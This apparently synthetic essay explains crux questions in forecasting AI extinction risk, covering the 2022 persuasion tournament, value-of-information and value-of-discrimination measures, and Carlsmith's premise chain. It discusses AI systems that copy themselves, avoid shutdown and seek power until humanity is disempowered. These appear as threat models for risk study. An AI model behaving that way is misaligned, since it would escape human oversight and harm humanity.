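# Crux questions in forecasting AI extinction risk

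## What a crux question is and why forecasters use them

Some researchers try to estimate the probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause human extinction this century. Informed people's estimates range from far below 1% to well above 20%, and nobody can score them in time to learn from the results. A crux question is a smaller question whose answer would change someone's forecast of the large one. An example is whether an independent evaluator will report, before 2030, that an AI system can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. A forecaster estimates the probability of that event, then the probability of extinction if it happens and if it does not. Forecasters can compare these estimates to see which smaller questions they disagree about, some of which will have answers within a few years.

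### The tournament of 2022

Much of the work on cruxes starts from forecasters' failure to agree. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Bridget Williams, writing with the institute, counts 169 participants: 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accurate short-range forecasts. They worked in teams through four stages and wrote out their reasons, and the institute offered prizes for rationales that improved other people's forecasts. It could not wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so for distant dates it used "reciprocal scoring", in which participants also predicted the answers of the other experts and superforecasters and scored higher the closer they came.

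Rose Hadshar gives the median forecasts in her account of the AI questions. "Catastrophe" here means that AI kills more than 10% of humans within five years, and "extinction" means that AI reduces the human population to below 5,000.

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
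| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The expert rows are based on about 30 people. Even so, the gap on extinction by 2100 is roughly eightfold, and months of argument did not close it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) reports that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants, although they were offered money for persuading others.

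This is odd because the two sides agreed so much about the near future. Superforecasters expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and experts expected it in 2030, a modest difference compared with the one on extinction. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that the strongest proponents of AI risk made extreme forecasts at long range but not at short range, and suggest that people look for confirming evidence more freely as the risk of embarrassing feedback falls. That may well be part of the explanation, but there are more mundane ones too. In the discussion under the institute's announcement, one reader cites dropout rates of 19% for superforecasters and 51% for experts, and participants complain of hasty notes and of feedback that took more than a week to arrive.

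Forecasters' scores so far do little to show who is right about extinction risk. Hadshar reports that those who did best at reciprocal scoring gave lower risks, with the top fifth of superforecasters putting AI extinction by 2100 at 0.088% and the top fifth of experts at 0.24%. This is weak support for the sceptics, because the expert figure comes from five people and superforecasters owed their lead to predicting other superforecasters, a small circle whose members often discuss forecasts with one another. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) covers 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025, on which the two groups performed about equally well. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* adds that short-run accuracy did not correlate with beliefs about existential risk. So a good record on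 whichever questions resolve first is little guide to whom to believe on extinction. Near-term questions can help only if someone picks them for their bearing on extinction risk.

### Today's forecast as a weighted average

Write U for the ultimate question, here whether AI causes the catastrophe by a stated date, and C for the crux. The conditional probability P(U|C) is the probability of U on the assumption that C happens, and P(U|not C) is the probability of U on the assumption that it does not. The law of total probability connects both to the forecast a person holds now:

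P(U) = P(C) × P(U|C) + P(not C) × P(U|not C)

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, give a worked case. A forecaster who puts AI catastrophe at 25% finds a crux that she thinks 20% likely. If it happened, her forecast would fall to 6.2%, and if it did not, her forecast would rise to 29.7%. The two branches contribute 0.20 × 6.2% = 1.24% and 0.80 × 29.7% = 23.76%, which add up to the 25% she started with. (The crux in this case has to be good news of some kind, perhaps a breakthrough in making AI systems safe.)

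The present forecast is a weighted average of the two conditional forecasts, so it must lie between them. Someone who would worry more if C happened must therefore worry at least slightly less if the deadline passes without it. Researchers can use this to check whether a person's answers are consistent. A question is worthless as a crux if both conditional forecasts are the same. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) gives the example of whether the Red Sox will win the World Series, since the answer would not change anyone's forecast of an AI catastrophe.

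### Steps and indicators

People often run together two ways of breaking up a forecast. One is to list steps that must all occur for the outcome to occur, and to multiply their probabilities, each on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI has this form. Hadshar reproduces its first four premises with his numbers:

- it becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems of the relevant, highly capable kind (65%);
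- there are strong incentives to build and deploy them (80%);
- systems that do not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than superficially attractive ones that do (40%);
- some deployed systems do seek power in ways with a very high impact, say over $1 trillion of damage (65%).

The product is about 13.5%.

In the notation above, a necessary step is a crux for which P(U|not C) is zero. The second half of the sum is then also zero, leaving only P(C) × P(U|C), which is why multiplying works.

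An indicator doesn't have to be a step toward the outcome. A falling barometer signals that rain is more likely but doesn't help cause it, and rain sometimes comes without the warning. The forecaster therefore has to include both halves of the sum, because leaving out the second can make the estimate badly wrong. If the forecaster in the worked case treated her crux as a necessary step, she would multiply 20% by 6.2% and get 1.2%, when her actual forecast is 25%. The same confusion leads people to object that catastrophe could happen without the crux. That is a serious criticism of a crux presented as a necessary step, but not of an indicator, because the forecaster has already estimated that probability.

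Karger and colleagues describe the simplest use of indicators, a cluster of short-range questions that stands in for a long-range outcome. In their example, the outcome is major upheaval in white-collar work caused by AI by about 2040, and experts in 2015 named three early warning signs. The questions in a good cluster correlate strongly with the outcome and weakly with each other. A cluster needs no theory about which event comes first, but a conditional tree does, because it puts the questions in order and asks each on the assumption that earlier ones came out a given way. In Karger and colleagues' illustrative tree, AI has an even chance of becoming strong at software engineering by 2030. If it does, there is a 45% chance of growth in world output above 15% a year by 2045. If it does not, the chance is 10%, which makes the overall chance 27.5%. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, in *Conditional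 Trees* (2024), call such structures "simplified Bayesian networks", after the diagrams statisticians use to show which variables depend on which.

All of these links are judgements. Karger and colleagues admit that they cannot objectively ensure that the people who nominate warning signs choose well, and that nobody knows how fast the connection between a near event and a distant one weakens.

### Where a disagreement can sit

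Two people who disagree about U may disagree about whether the crux will happen, or about what it would mean if it did. Suppose a worried forecaster and a sceptic both give catastrophe a 20% chance if AI learns to improve its own code by 2030, and a 1% chance if it does not. The worried forecaster gives that event a 90% chance and the sceptic gives it 5%, so their overall forecasts of catastrophe are 18.1% and about 2%. They disagree only about whether the crux will happen, so their disagreement will end by 2030, when they know whether it did.

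Suppose instead that both forecasters think the event is 50% likely, but the worried one sees it as a much stronger sign of danger. The gap between their risk estimates will widen if the event happens and shrink if it doesn't. As long as the worried forecaster's estimate stays higher either way, the average of the two possible gaps, weighted by the probability they agree on, equals the current gap. Learning whether the event happened therefore doesn't bring their estimates closer on average.

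The evidence from 2022 looks more like the second case. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence, defined as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour or an equally profound transformation, had arrived by 2070. Among those who replied, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%. The ratio between the groups narrowed from about nine to six, while the gap in percentage points nearly tripled. If the groups had disagreed mainly about whether such AI was coming, the assumption should have brought their forecasts close together, but it did not. The exact figures should be treated with caution because the follow-up question used the term "human extinction" without repeating the tournament's definition. But Rosenberg and colleagues found the same pattern in their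 2023 debate between sceptics and people concerned about AI. Both camps saw about a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100, but they remained far apart on the risk of catastrophe.

The Forecasting Research Institute still uses this method. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), it asked its panel many of the questions under specific scenarios of AI progress to isolate the risk that rapid progress would add.

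### Red flags

In conversation, "crux" often means any event that would greatly change a person's mind. Rosenberg and colleagues call such an event, which may be very unlikely, a "red flag". They reserve "crux" for an event that has a large expected effect on a person's view, which is the size of the change weighted by the event's probability.

The self-copying AI in the opening example shows the difference. In Luisa Rodriguez's interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, the institute's research director, recalls that the sceptics gave that finding about a 1% chance, and that it would have raised their forecast of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. Although that is a tenfold rise, the sceptics could expect to learn almost nothing from the question by 2030, because they saw a 99% chance of no such finding, which by the law of total probability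 would lower their forecast only to about 0.09%. The same question could be a strong crux for someone who thought the finding fairly likely.

Karger and colleagues make the point with war. A Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo would transform anyone's estimate of nuclear extinction, but they give it a chance below 0.001%. Naval skirmishes in the South China Sea, which they put at 1% to 10%, would barely move the estimate. They advise question writers to aim somewhere in between. Red flags do have a use of their own, since a government may want to watch for an event that it does not expect to see. (Two measures, value of information and value of discrimination, turn the idea of mattering in expectation into numbers.)

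### Where the word comes from

The term comes from "double crux", a technique for productive disagreement that the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) developed for its reasoning workshops. Two people who disagree about a claim A, for example that middle school pupils should wear uniforms, look for a second claim B that they also disagree about and that would change either person's mind about A. In CFAR's example, B is that uniforms make it harder for rich and poor pupils to judge one another by their clothes. The supporter would give up A if she learned that B was false, and the opponent would accept A if he learned that B was true. They can then investigate B, which is ideally more concrete than A.

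Forecasters use a looser definition, in which a crux need only shift a probability and may matter to just one of the two people. CFAR's instructions already allowed for disagreements between 60% and 90% confidence and told people to attach numbers to vague terms. Duncan Sabien, in *Double Crux*, names Aumann's agreement theorem among the ideas behind the technique. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that two rational people with the same prior beliefs must hold the same probability if their current probabilities are common knowledge between them. By that standard, the tournament's participants should have ended much closer together, unless they started from different prior beliefs or reasoned imperfectly.

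A second precursor is adversarial collaboration, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman championed as an alternative to exchanging hostile papers. In the usual protocol, as Rosenberg and colleagues describe it, each side shows that it can state the other's view fairly, often under a neutral umpire, and both agree in advance which data would shift their views. The third is the psychologist Philip Tetlock's research on forecasting tournaments, which ran into the problem that questions that resolve quickly tend to be of doubtful relevance, while the relevant ones take decades. Tetlock used clusters of short-range questions to try to get some speed and some relevance. He also co-wrote the 2022 proposal and the 2023 debate study.

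### What counts as the catastrophe

Studies ask different ultimate questions. The tournament defined extinction as a population below 5,000. Rosenberg and colleagues asked about "existential catastrophe", meaning extinction or an unrecoverable collapse. The collapse had to begin before 2100 and keep either annual world output below $1 trillion or the population below one million for at least a million years. McCaslin and colleagues asked about human extinction. The philosopher Toby Ord's 10% estimate for AI, which often appears alongside these studies, is for the destruction of humanity's long-term potential by 2120.

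A world in which half a million people survive indefinitely would count as a catastrophe in the 2023 study but not as extinction in the tournament. A world in which billions live on under the permanent control of machines could count under Ord's definition but under none of the others. The wording can change the estimates a good deal. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked instead about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the sceptics' median was 1%, about eight times their final figure for existential catastrophe. The tournament's medians for extinction from all causes combined, 6% among experts and 1% among superforecasters, are sometimes misreported as estimates of extinction from AI.

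## How the value of a crux is calculated

Rosenberg and colleagues introduce their measure of a crux's value with an imaginary forecaster, Alice, who gives AI catastrophe a 20% chance. She thinks there is a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will show that it can copy itself and avoid shutdown. If that happened, she would raise her forecast to 28%. To be consistent, she would have to lower it to 15.7% if it didn't.

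A useful score has to count how far Alice's forecast moves in either direction, because the average change is always zero. She expects a rise of 8 points with probability 35% and a fall of about 4.3 points with probability 65%, and the two cancel. The same is true of anyone whose forecasts are consistent, because a person who expects to become more worried on average should already be more worried. Midway through the 2023 debate, one sceptic saw perhaps an even chance of changing their mind within seven years, almost certainly towards a higher forecast. The sceptic realised that their current forecast must be too low and raised it tenfold.

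### Value of information

Value of information (VOI) is the average distance a forecast moves, with each branch weighted by its probability:

VOI = P(C) × D[P(U|C) ‖ P(U)] + P(not C) × D[P(U|not C) ‖ P(U)]

D stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which statisticians use to measure how different one probability distribution is from another. For a yes-or-no question, the divergence of a new forecast a from an old forecast b is:

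D[a ‖ b] = a × log(a/b) + (1 − a) × log((1 − a)/(1 − b))

The logarithms here are base 10, which reproduces the published figures. The formula is easier to understand through the log score, which is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. Someone who gave 80% to an event that happens scores −0.10, someone who gave it 20% scores −0.70, and someone who was certain of it scores zero, the best possible score. D[a ‖ b] is how much better a forecaster would score on average by reporting a instead of b, if a is the right probability. VOI is then the improvement Alice expects in her log score on the ultimate question from learning the crux's answer.

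For Alice, the divergence is 0.00797 if the event happens and 0.00267 if it does not. Her VOI is 0.35 × 0.00797 + 0.65 × 0.00267, or about 0.0045.

Nobody has much feel for a number like 0.0045, so the institute compares it with the most that any question could achieve. The best conceivable question is the ultimate question itself, answered by an infallible oracle. The forecast would then go to 100% with probability P(U) and to zero otherwise, and the VOI formula reduces to:

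Maximum VOI = −P(U) × log P(U) − P(not U) × log P(not U)

This is the entropy of the forecast, the standard measure of its uncertainty. For a forecast of 20%, it is 0.2173. Dividing 0.0045 by 0.2173 gives Alice's percent of maximum (POM), 2.08%.

That is comparable to what the concerned participants got from some of their best questions, though it may look small for a question that would move her by 4 or 8 points. Even the question in the earlier example, which would move a forecaster from 25% to either 6.2% or 29.7%, captures only about 5% of what an oracle could tell her.

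The same VOI can also be calculated from entropy. Alice's entropy is 0.2173 now and will average 0.2128 once she knows whether the event happened, and the difference is her VOI. The two methods agree only when averaged over both answers. If the event happens, her forecast moves to 28%, which is closer to 50%, and her entropy rises to 0.2575. McCaslin and colleagues mistakenly say in a footnote that the divergence on a "yes" equals the fall in entropy on a "yes", but this does not affect the scores they calculate.

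### What goes into the formula

Participants in the 2023 debate gave P(C) and P(U|C), and the researchers calculated P(U|not C) from those and each person's overall forecast. This saves effort and guarantees that the numbers add up, but any careless answer distorts the calculated number. Suppose someone whose overall forecast is 20% gives a crux an 80% chance and says her forecast would be 26% if it happened. Those two answers already account for 20.8 percentage points of risk (0.8 × 26%), so her forecast if the crux didn't happen would have to be negative.

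P(U|C) can also be read in two ways. A forecaster might consider the effect of the event alone, with everything else held fixed, or everything the event would reveal about the world in 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues believe that most participants did the latter. They give the example of American AI regulation, which might reduce risk but might also be a sign that AI had become alarming enough for Congress to act. Someone who thought a law was good could therefore still become more worried on hearing that it had passed. A high VOI means that an event would be informative, but causing or preventing the event might not change the risk.

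The researchers calculate VOI for each person before they take a median, and the order affects the result. For example, the earlier question about self-copying AI depends on the findings of an evaluator such as METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. The concerned group's median forecast of catastrophe was 25% both at the start and assuming a positive finding, so a VOI calculated from those medians would be zero. The group's median VOI was actually 0.0032, among its highest, because some members would have become more worried and others less.

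These scores apply to one question at a time. Adding them up across questions would count the same information twice wherever cruxes are correlated.

### Why logarithms, and why sceptics score so low

Rosenberg and colleagues chose a logarithmic measure because many of their forecasters were working with very small probabilities. In their view, a change from 0.1% to 0.2% is often more significant than one from 15% to 18%.

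The researchers' intuition is that a move from 0.1% to 0.2% should count for more than one from 15% to 18%, but their formula only partly reflects this. On a scale of squared differences, like the one behind the widely used Brier score, the move from 15% to 18% counts 900 times as much as the other. On the Kullback–Leibler scale, which their formula uses, it still counts about nine times as much, because the divergence multiplies each logarithm by a probability, and the probabilities of catastrophe in the smaller move are tiny. The doubling from 0.1% to 0.2% counts for more only with POM, which divides each divergence by the entropy of the starting forecast. It is then worth about 4.9%, against 0.8% for the move from 15% to 18%.

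The entropy also explains why someone who gives an AI catastrophe a 0.1% chance can have only a tiny VOI. She is already almost certain that it won't happen, so she expects even an oracle to confirm her view. Her maximum VOI is 0.0034, while the maximum for someone at 25% is 0.244, about seventy times as much.

The same limit applies to sources of information less reliable than an oracle. A sceptic whose forecast is 0.1% can't see more than a 10% chance of one day raising it to 1%, because that possibility alone would put her present forecast above 0.1%. McCaslin and colleagues give the more extreme case of Adeeb, who puts the probability of extinction at one in a million and so can allow at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of ever learning something that raises it to 0.1%.

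A forecaster with the sceptics' median answers on the METR question sees a 1% chance of a tenfold rise in her forecast. Her VOI is about 0.00006, less than a seventieth of Alice's, but as a percentage of the maximum it is 1.8%, close to Alice's 2.08%. Almost all of that value comes from the branch she considers 1% likely. The line between red flags and cruxes is therefore somewhat blurred, since an improbable event can be a fairly good crux for someone who expects to learn very little from anything.

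VOI is better for finding questions that will change forecasts by a noticeable amount, and POM is better for comparing how well questions work for very different people. But POM depends on ratios between tiny probabilities, which people probably can't estimate reliably. The sceptic who raised a forecast tenfold later struggled over how many zeros to write, then revised the forecast again "with frankly very little in the way of logic".

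Researchers can also calculate how much one group expects the other to learn, by combining the other group's conditional forecasts with the first group's probability for the crux. The sceptics' median VOI on the METR question was 0.00000076. When Rosenberg and colleagues used the concerned group's probabilities for the finding instead of the sceptics', the median rose to 0.000091, about 120 times as much, and the question moved from eighth place to second. The concerned group thus expected the sceptics to learn more from the question than the sceptics themselves expected. The researchers point out that this disagreement is an opportunity for a bet.

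### Value of discrimination

A question can be informative to two people without bringing them any closer together. Value of discrimination (VOD) measures how much their disagreement is expected to shrink, so it needs a measure of disagreement first. For two forecasts p and q, the institute adds the divergences in both directions:

Disagreement = D[p ‖ q] + D[q ‖ p] = (p − q) × (log-odds of p − log-odds of q)

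The log-odds of p is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). The sum is what the first person would gain in log score by adopting the second's forecast if the second is right, plus what the second would gain by adopting the first's forecast if the first is right. It includes both gains because nobody knows who is right.

The right-hand side shows that this kind of disagreement is the gap in probability multiplied by the gap in log-odds. The two gaps can move in opposite directions, as they did in the follow-up to the 2022 tournament. Assuming that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive brought the experts' and superforecasters' medians closer as a ratio but further apart in percentage points. On the institute's measure, the disagreement between those medians rose from 0.017 to 0.040.

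VOD is the disagreement now minus the average disagreement after the crux resolves:

VOD = disagreement now − [w × disagreement if C + (1 − w) × disagreement if not C]

A positive result indicates a convergent crux, and a negative one a divergent crux. The weight w is a compromise between the two people's probabilities for C. To find it, the researchers convert each probability to odds, multiply the two, take the square root and convert the result back to a probability. They prefer this geometric mean of odds to a geometric mean of probabilities because it makes the compromise probabilities for C and not C add up to one.

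An example in the second appendix of the debate study confirms the formula. One person is 99% sure that AGI is coming, and another gives it a 1% chance. The first puts the chance of catastrophe at 60% with or without AGI. The second puts it at 1% overall, based on 60% if AGI arrives and 0.4% if it doesn't. Their disagreement is now 1.28, and it would fall to zero if AGI arrived and rise to 1.53 if it didn't. Their odds on AGI are 99 to 1 and 1 to 99, so the compromise weight is exactly 50% and the VOD is just over 0.51 (the appendix gives 0.52).

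POM for a pair is VOD divided by the pair's present disagreement, which is the most a question could remove. In this example, POM is about 40%. Negative values have no corresponding limit, because two people who nearly agree now could later disagree widely.

### Blake and Yael

Blake and Yael are aliases for a sceptic and a concerned participant in the debate. They were in the middle when the researchers ranked all the pairs of opponents by POM on the METR question. The formula for disagreement gives the last column below.

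| | Blake | Yael | Gap in points | Disagreement, log scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the METR finding | 15% | 31.5% | | |
| Catastrophe, now | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 | 0.493 |
| Catastrophe, if METR finds it | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 | 0.696 |
| Catastrophe, if it does not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 | 0.401 |

The geometric mean of their odds gives the finding a 22.17% chance. Their expected disagreement is therefore 0.2217 × 0.696 + 0.7783 × 0.401, or about 0.466. That is 0.026, or 5.35%, less than their current disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues report the same percentage for this crux, which was one of their best convergent cruxes.

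They also report that the gap is expected to narrow from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48, but they appear to have mixed two scales. Weighting the gaps of 30.3 and 19.2 points directly gives about 21.7 points, a reduction of 1.0 point or 4.6%. Cutting 22.7 by 5.35% gives 21.48, but that percentage belongs to the log scale. The difference is small, but a reader who recalculates the gap from the published forecasts will not get 21.48.

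A positive finding would widen the disagreement between Blake and Yael, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake would barely react. They are expected to converge only because a negative answer is more likely and would lower Yael's estimate of the risk by 3.5 points.

### How much of the gap is about the crux

Blake and Yael disagree about whether METR will report such a finding and how dangerous AI is in either case. Rosenberg and colleagues do not report how much of the 22.7 points comes from each disagreement, but we can calculate it from their data with simple arithmetic.

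Suppose Yael kept both of her conditional forecasts and adopted Blake's 15% for the finding. Her forecast of catastrophe would fall from 22.9% to 21.1%, which removes 1.8 points of the gap. Suppose instead that Blake adopted Yael's 31.5%. His forecast would rise by 0.004 points, since the finding makes so little difference to him. The amount due to their disagreement about C therefore depends on who does the adopting, and the usual solution is to take the average, about 0.9 points. Written out in full, with Δ for Yael's figure minus Blake's:

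Gap = ΔP(C) × (average effect of C) + (average P(C)) × ΔP(U|C) + (average P(not C)) × ΔP(U|not C)

The effect of C on a person's forecast is P(U|C) − P(U|not C), which is 11.1 points for Yael and 0.02 for Blake. The three terms are roughly 0.9, 7.0 and 14.7 points, and before rounding they add up to the full gap.

So about 21.8 of the 22.7 points lie in the conditional forecasts. Yael and Blake could settle today whether METR will find anything by 2030 and still disagree almost as much as before. They may still have a crux, but something other than this question makes Yael a hundred times as worried as Blake.

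### Agreeing on the crux rules out convergence

Two people who give C the same probability cannot expect its answer to narrow the percentage-point gap between their forecasts. This holds for any shared probability, including the 50% that the earlier pair gave C.

The proof is short. Let c be the probability they share. Let g₁ be the first person's forecast of catastrophe minus the second's if C happens, and let g₀ be the same difference if it does not. Each person's present forecast is an average of two conditional forecasts, and both people use the same weights, so:

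Gap now = c × g₁ + (1 − c) × g₀

If the same person is more worried in both cases, g₁ and g₀ have the same sign. The right-hand side is then also the average size of the future gap, so the expected gap equals the present one. If a different person is more worried in each case, the two terms partly cancel today. They will not cancel later, because only one case will happen, so the expected gap is larger than the present one.

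For example, suppose one person puts the risk of extinction from AI at 20% and another puts it at 15%, and both give some event an even chance. The first would fall to 10% if the event happened and rise to 30% if it didn't. The second would rise to 25% if it happened and fall to 5% if it didn't. They are 5 points apart now, but they would be 15 points apart if the event happened and 25 if it didn't, or 20 on average.

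The same limit applies on the log scale. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is convex in its two arguments together, so averaging two pairs of forecasts never produces more disagreement than the pairs had on average. When two people assign the same probability to C, their current pair of forecasts is such an average. Their VOD is therefore at most zero, however important the crux is to either of them.

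Anyone looking for convergent cruxes can quickly rule out questions on which two people already give similar probabilities. Such a question cannot bring their forecasts of extinction risk closer on average, and it will usually count as divergent if the answer would change one person's forecast more than the other's. It may still be well worth asking, since it could show that they interpret the same evidence differently.

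### A probability that neither person holds

The result also raises a difficulty about the weight w. Two people who agree on the probability of C cannot expect to converge, yet the VOD formula shows Blake and Yael converging while treating them as if they agreed on 22.17%. The convergence comes from substituting that figure for their own probabilities. With a 22.17% chance of the finding, Yael's conditional forecasts imply a 21.9% chance of catastrophe, a point lower than the 22.9% she believes. Blake's still imply about 0.2%. The gap between these implied forecasts is 21.7 points, the same as the "expected" gap after the crux resolves. In effect, the formula lowers Yael's forecast by a point at the outset and counts the narrowing as an effect of the news.

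What each of them should expect looks rather different:

| Probability given to the finding | Expected gap in points | Change in disagreement, log scale |
|---|---|---|
| Blake's, 15% | 20.9 | −9.6% |
| The compromise, 22.17% | 21.7 | −5.35% |
| Yael's, 31.5% | 22.7 | +0.2% |

Blake expects the answer to bring them closer, because he thinks Yael overrates the chance of a finding and will probably be reassured. Yael expects almost no convergence. The 5.35% is an estimate for an outsider who weights their opinions on C equally, which is reasonable for a researcher trying to stay neutral. But it describes neither participant's beliefs well, and publishing all three figures would be more informative.

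In the appendix's AGI example, the believer and the doubter expect their disagreement to move in opposite directions. The believer, who gives AGI a 99% chance of appearing, expects the disagreement of 1.28 to disappear almost entirely. The doubter, who gives it a 1% chance, expects the disagreement to grow to about 1.52, because in the doubter's view AGI probably won't appear and the believer will stay at 60% regardless. The doubter would therefore not agree that a score of 0.52 represents considerable progress.

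The score also depends on the method of averaging. An ordinary average of Blake's and Yael's probabilities is 23.25%, and using it would reduce their score from 5.35% to 4.7%. The geometric mean of odds is pulled strongly towards the more extreme probability. If one person gives C a probability of zero, the compromise is zero, whatever the other person thinks.

### An ideal crux

None of this matters much when two people disagree only about whether the crux will happen. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of another imaginary pair, Alice, who puts the chance of AI extinction at 1%, and Bob, who puts it at 40%. The crux is whether AI will cause "transformative" economic growth by 2030. Alice thinks this has a 1% chance of happening, and Bob 44%. Both would raise their extinction forecasts to 90% if it happened. If it did not, Alice would lower hers to about 0.1% and Bob would lower his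 to about 0.7%.

Alice and Bob's disagreement would be zero in one case and very small in the other, so the VOD is 99.3% of its maximum. The split that left Blake and Yael with 0.9 points attributes about 38.5 of this pair's 39 points to the crux. The compromise weight hardly matters, because the expected gap afterwards is well under one point whether one uses Alice's probability, Bob's or anything in between.

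Such a question is also very informative to Alice and Bob individually, with a VOI of roughly 80% of the maximum for Alice and 75% for Bob. But this requires that Bob's fear of extinction rest almost entirely on one event in the next few years, and that he give it up if the event doesn't happen by then. Yael, who would still put the probability of catastrophe at 19.4% if METR found nothing by 2030, is worried about much more than one event.

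## Written arguments that multiply a chain of premises

Most of Yael's worry did not depend on the METR question. Forecasters can find what else their worry depends on by listing every step they think leads to catastrophe and giving each a probability. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, does this for one kind of catastrophe, in which AI systems seek power that nobody meant them to have and humanity permanently loses control by 2070. He wrote it at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. Hadshar's four premises are the first part of his argument, and two more complete it.

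### The six premises

The argument concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as scientific research, hacking or political strategy. They also make and carry out plans, and they understand the world well enough to see what they would gain from power over people. Carlsmith calls them APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". The first four premises are that such systems become feasible, that there are strong incentives to build them, that they are hard to align (that is, to keep from seeking power in unintended ways) and that some of them cause a trillion-dollar failure. Premise 5 is that their power-seeking then grows until it permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity (40%). Premise 6 is that this disempowerment is an existential catastrophe (loosely, that it drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity) (95%).

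The last two premises bring the product down from 13.5% to 5.1%, which Carlsmith rounds to 5%. He thinks premise 2 could fail because collections of specialised systems might do the work that seems to need a planner. He also thinks premise 4 could fail because people would probably see smaller accidents first and respond to them. A trillion dollars of damage is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and companies and governments would have strong reasons to avoid it. He admits that he thought little about premise 6, which would be false if the systems that took over created a good future of their own.

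Carlsmith doesn't put much weight on the exact overall probability. It ranged from about 1% to about 40% when he used low and high estimates for the premises, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he raised the overall probability to more than 10%, without giving new estimates for the premises.

### Same total, different reasons

Open Philanthropy invited reviewers to give their own probabilities for the premises. One reviewer, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives his in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later asked superforecasters the same questions, and Carlsmith reports their answers in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. The superforecasters first worked alone, then challenged one another on a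 shared platform, and made their last updates in May 2023.

All the figures below are percentages. The totals are the ones people stated, which don't always equal the product of their premises.

| | 1. Feasible | 2. Incentives | 3. Hard to align | 4. Major failure | 5. Disempowerment | 6. Catastrophe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | 85 | 100 | 90 | 95 | 95 | 100 | over 77 |
| Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 65 |
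| Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30 |
| Levinstein | 75 | 65 | 65 | 80 | 50 | 90 | 12 |
| Nanda | 65 | 50 | 70 | 63 | 64 | 98 | 9 |
| Carlsmith | 65 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 40 | 95 | 5 |
| Tarsney | 55 | 80 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 80 | 3.5 |
| Wallace | 10 | 80 | 30 | 95 | 75 | – | 2 |
| Anonymous engineer | 90 | 50 | 80 | 10 | 90 | 70 | 2 |
| Superforecasters (medians) | 80 | 90 | 58 | 25 | 5 | 40 | 1 |
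| Aschenbrenner | 25 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Garfinkel | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.4 |
| Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 |

(A twelfth reviewer skipped a premise and gave a total below 0.001%.)

Because the premises are multiplied, the ratio between two people's answers matters more than the difference. By ratio, the reviewers in the table disagree most about premise 3, where the highest answer is 900 times the lowest, and premise 5, where it is 190 times the lowest. Both low answers come from the philosopher David Thorstad, who wanted a better argument that AI systems would seek power at all and doubted that they could disempower humanity permanently. Without him, the largest ratios are about nine, on whether APS systems will be feasible by 2070 and whether they will cause a trillion-dollar failure. The ratio is six for premise 3, about five for premise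 5, and two for each of the other two premises.

The philosopher David Wallace and the anonymous engineer both put the overall probability at 2%, but they disagree by a factor of nine or more on two premises. Wallace doubts that anyone will build APS systems by 2070 but expects them to do great damage if someone does. The engineer is nearly sure that such systems will be feasible but expects people to correct them before they cause a major failure.

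Each premise is a necessary step, so P(U|C) is the total divided by the probability of the premise. If APS systems became feasible, Wallace's forecast would rise from 1.7% to about 17% (he gave no figure for premise 6, so this treats it as certain). The engineer's would rise from 2.3% to 2.5%. Their forecasts are close now but would then differ sharply, so the arrival of such systems is a divergent crux for them, which the totals alone would not reveal. A trillion-dollar failure of the kind premise 4 describes would bring the forecasts most of the way back together, at 75% and 63%.

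### What the superforecasters doubted

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises. Multiplying their medians gives a 42% chance that APS systems will be feasible, in demand and hard to align, twice his 21%. But they were much more optimistic about the last three premises, where their medians multiply to 0.5%, against his 25%. So evidence that AI is advancing quickly, or that aligning it is difficult, should do little to bring them closer to his view, because they already expect both. Even after a trillion-dollar failure, they would put the risk at only about 2%, while Carlsmith would put it at 38%.

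Part of this gap comes from premise 6, that a world run by AI systems would be a catastrophe. The superforecasters gave it only 40%, and Carlsmith considers it largely a question of ethics, on which he sees less reason to defer to them. No event before 2070 could settle that question. Without this premise, his product is about ten times theirs instead of 25 times.

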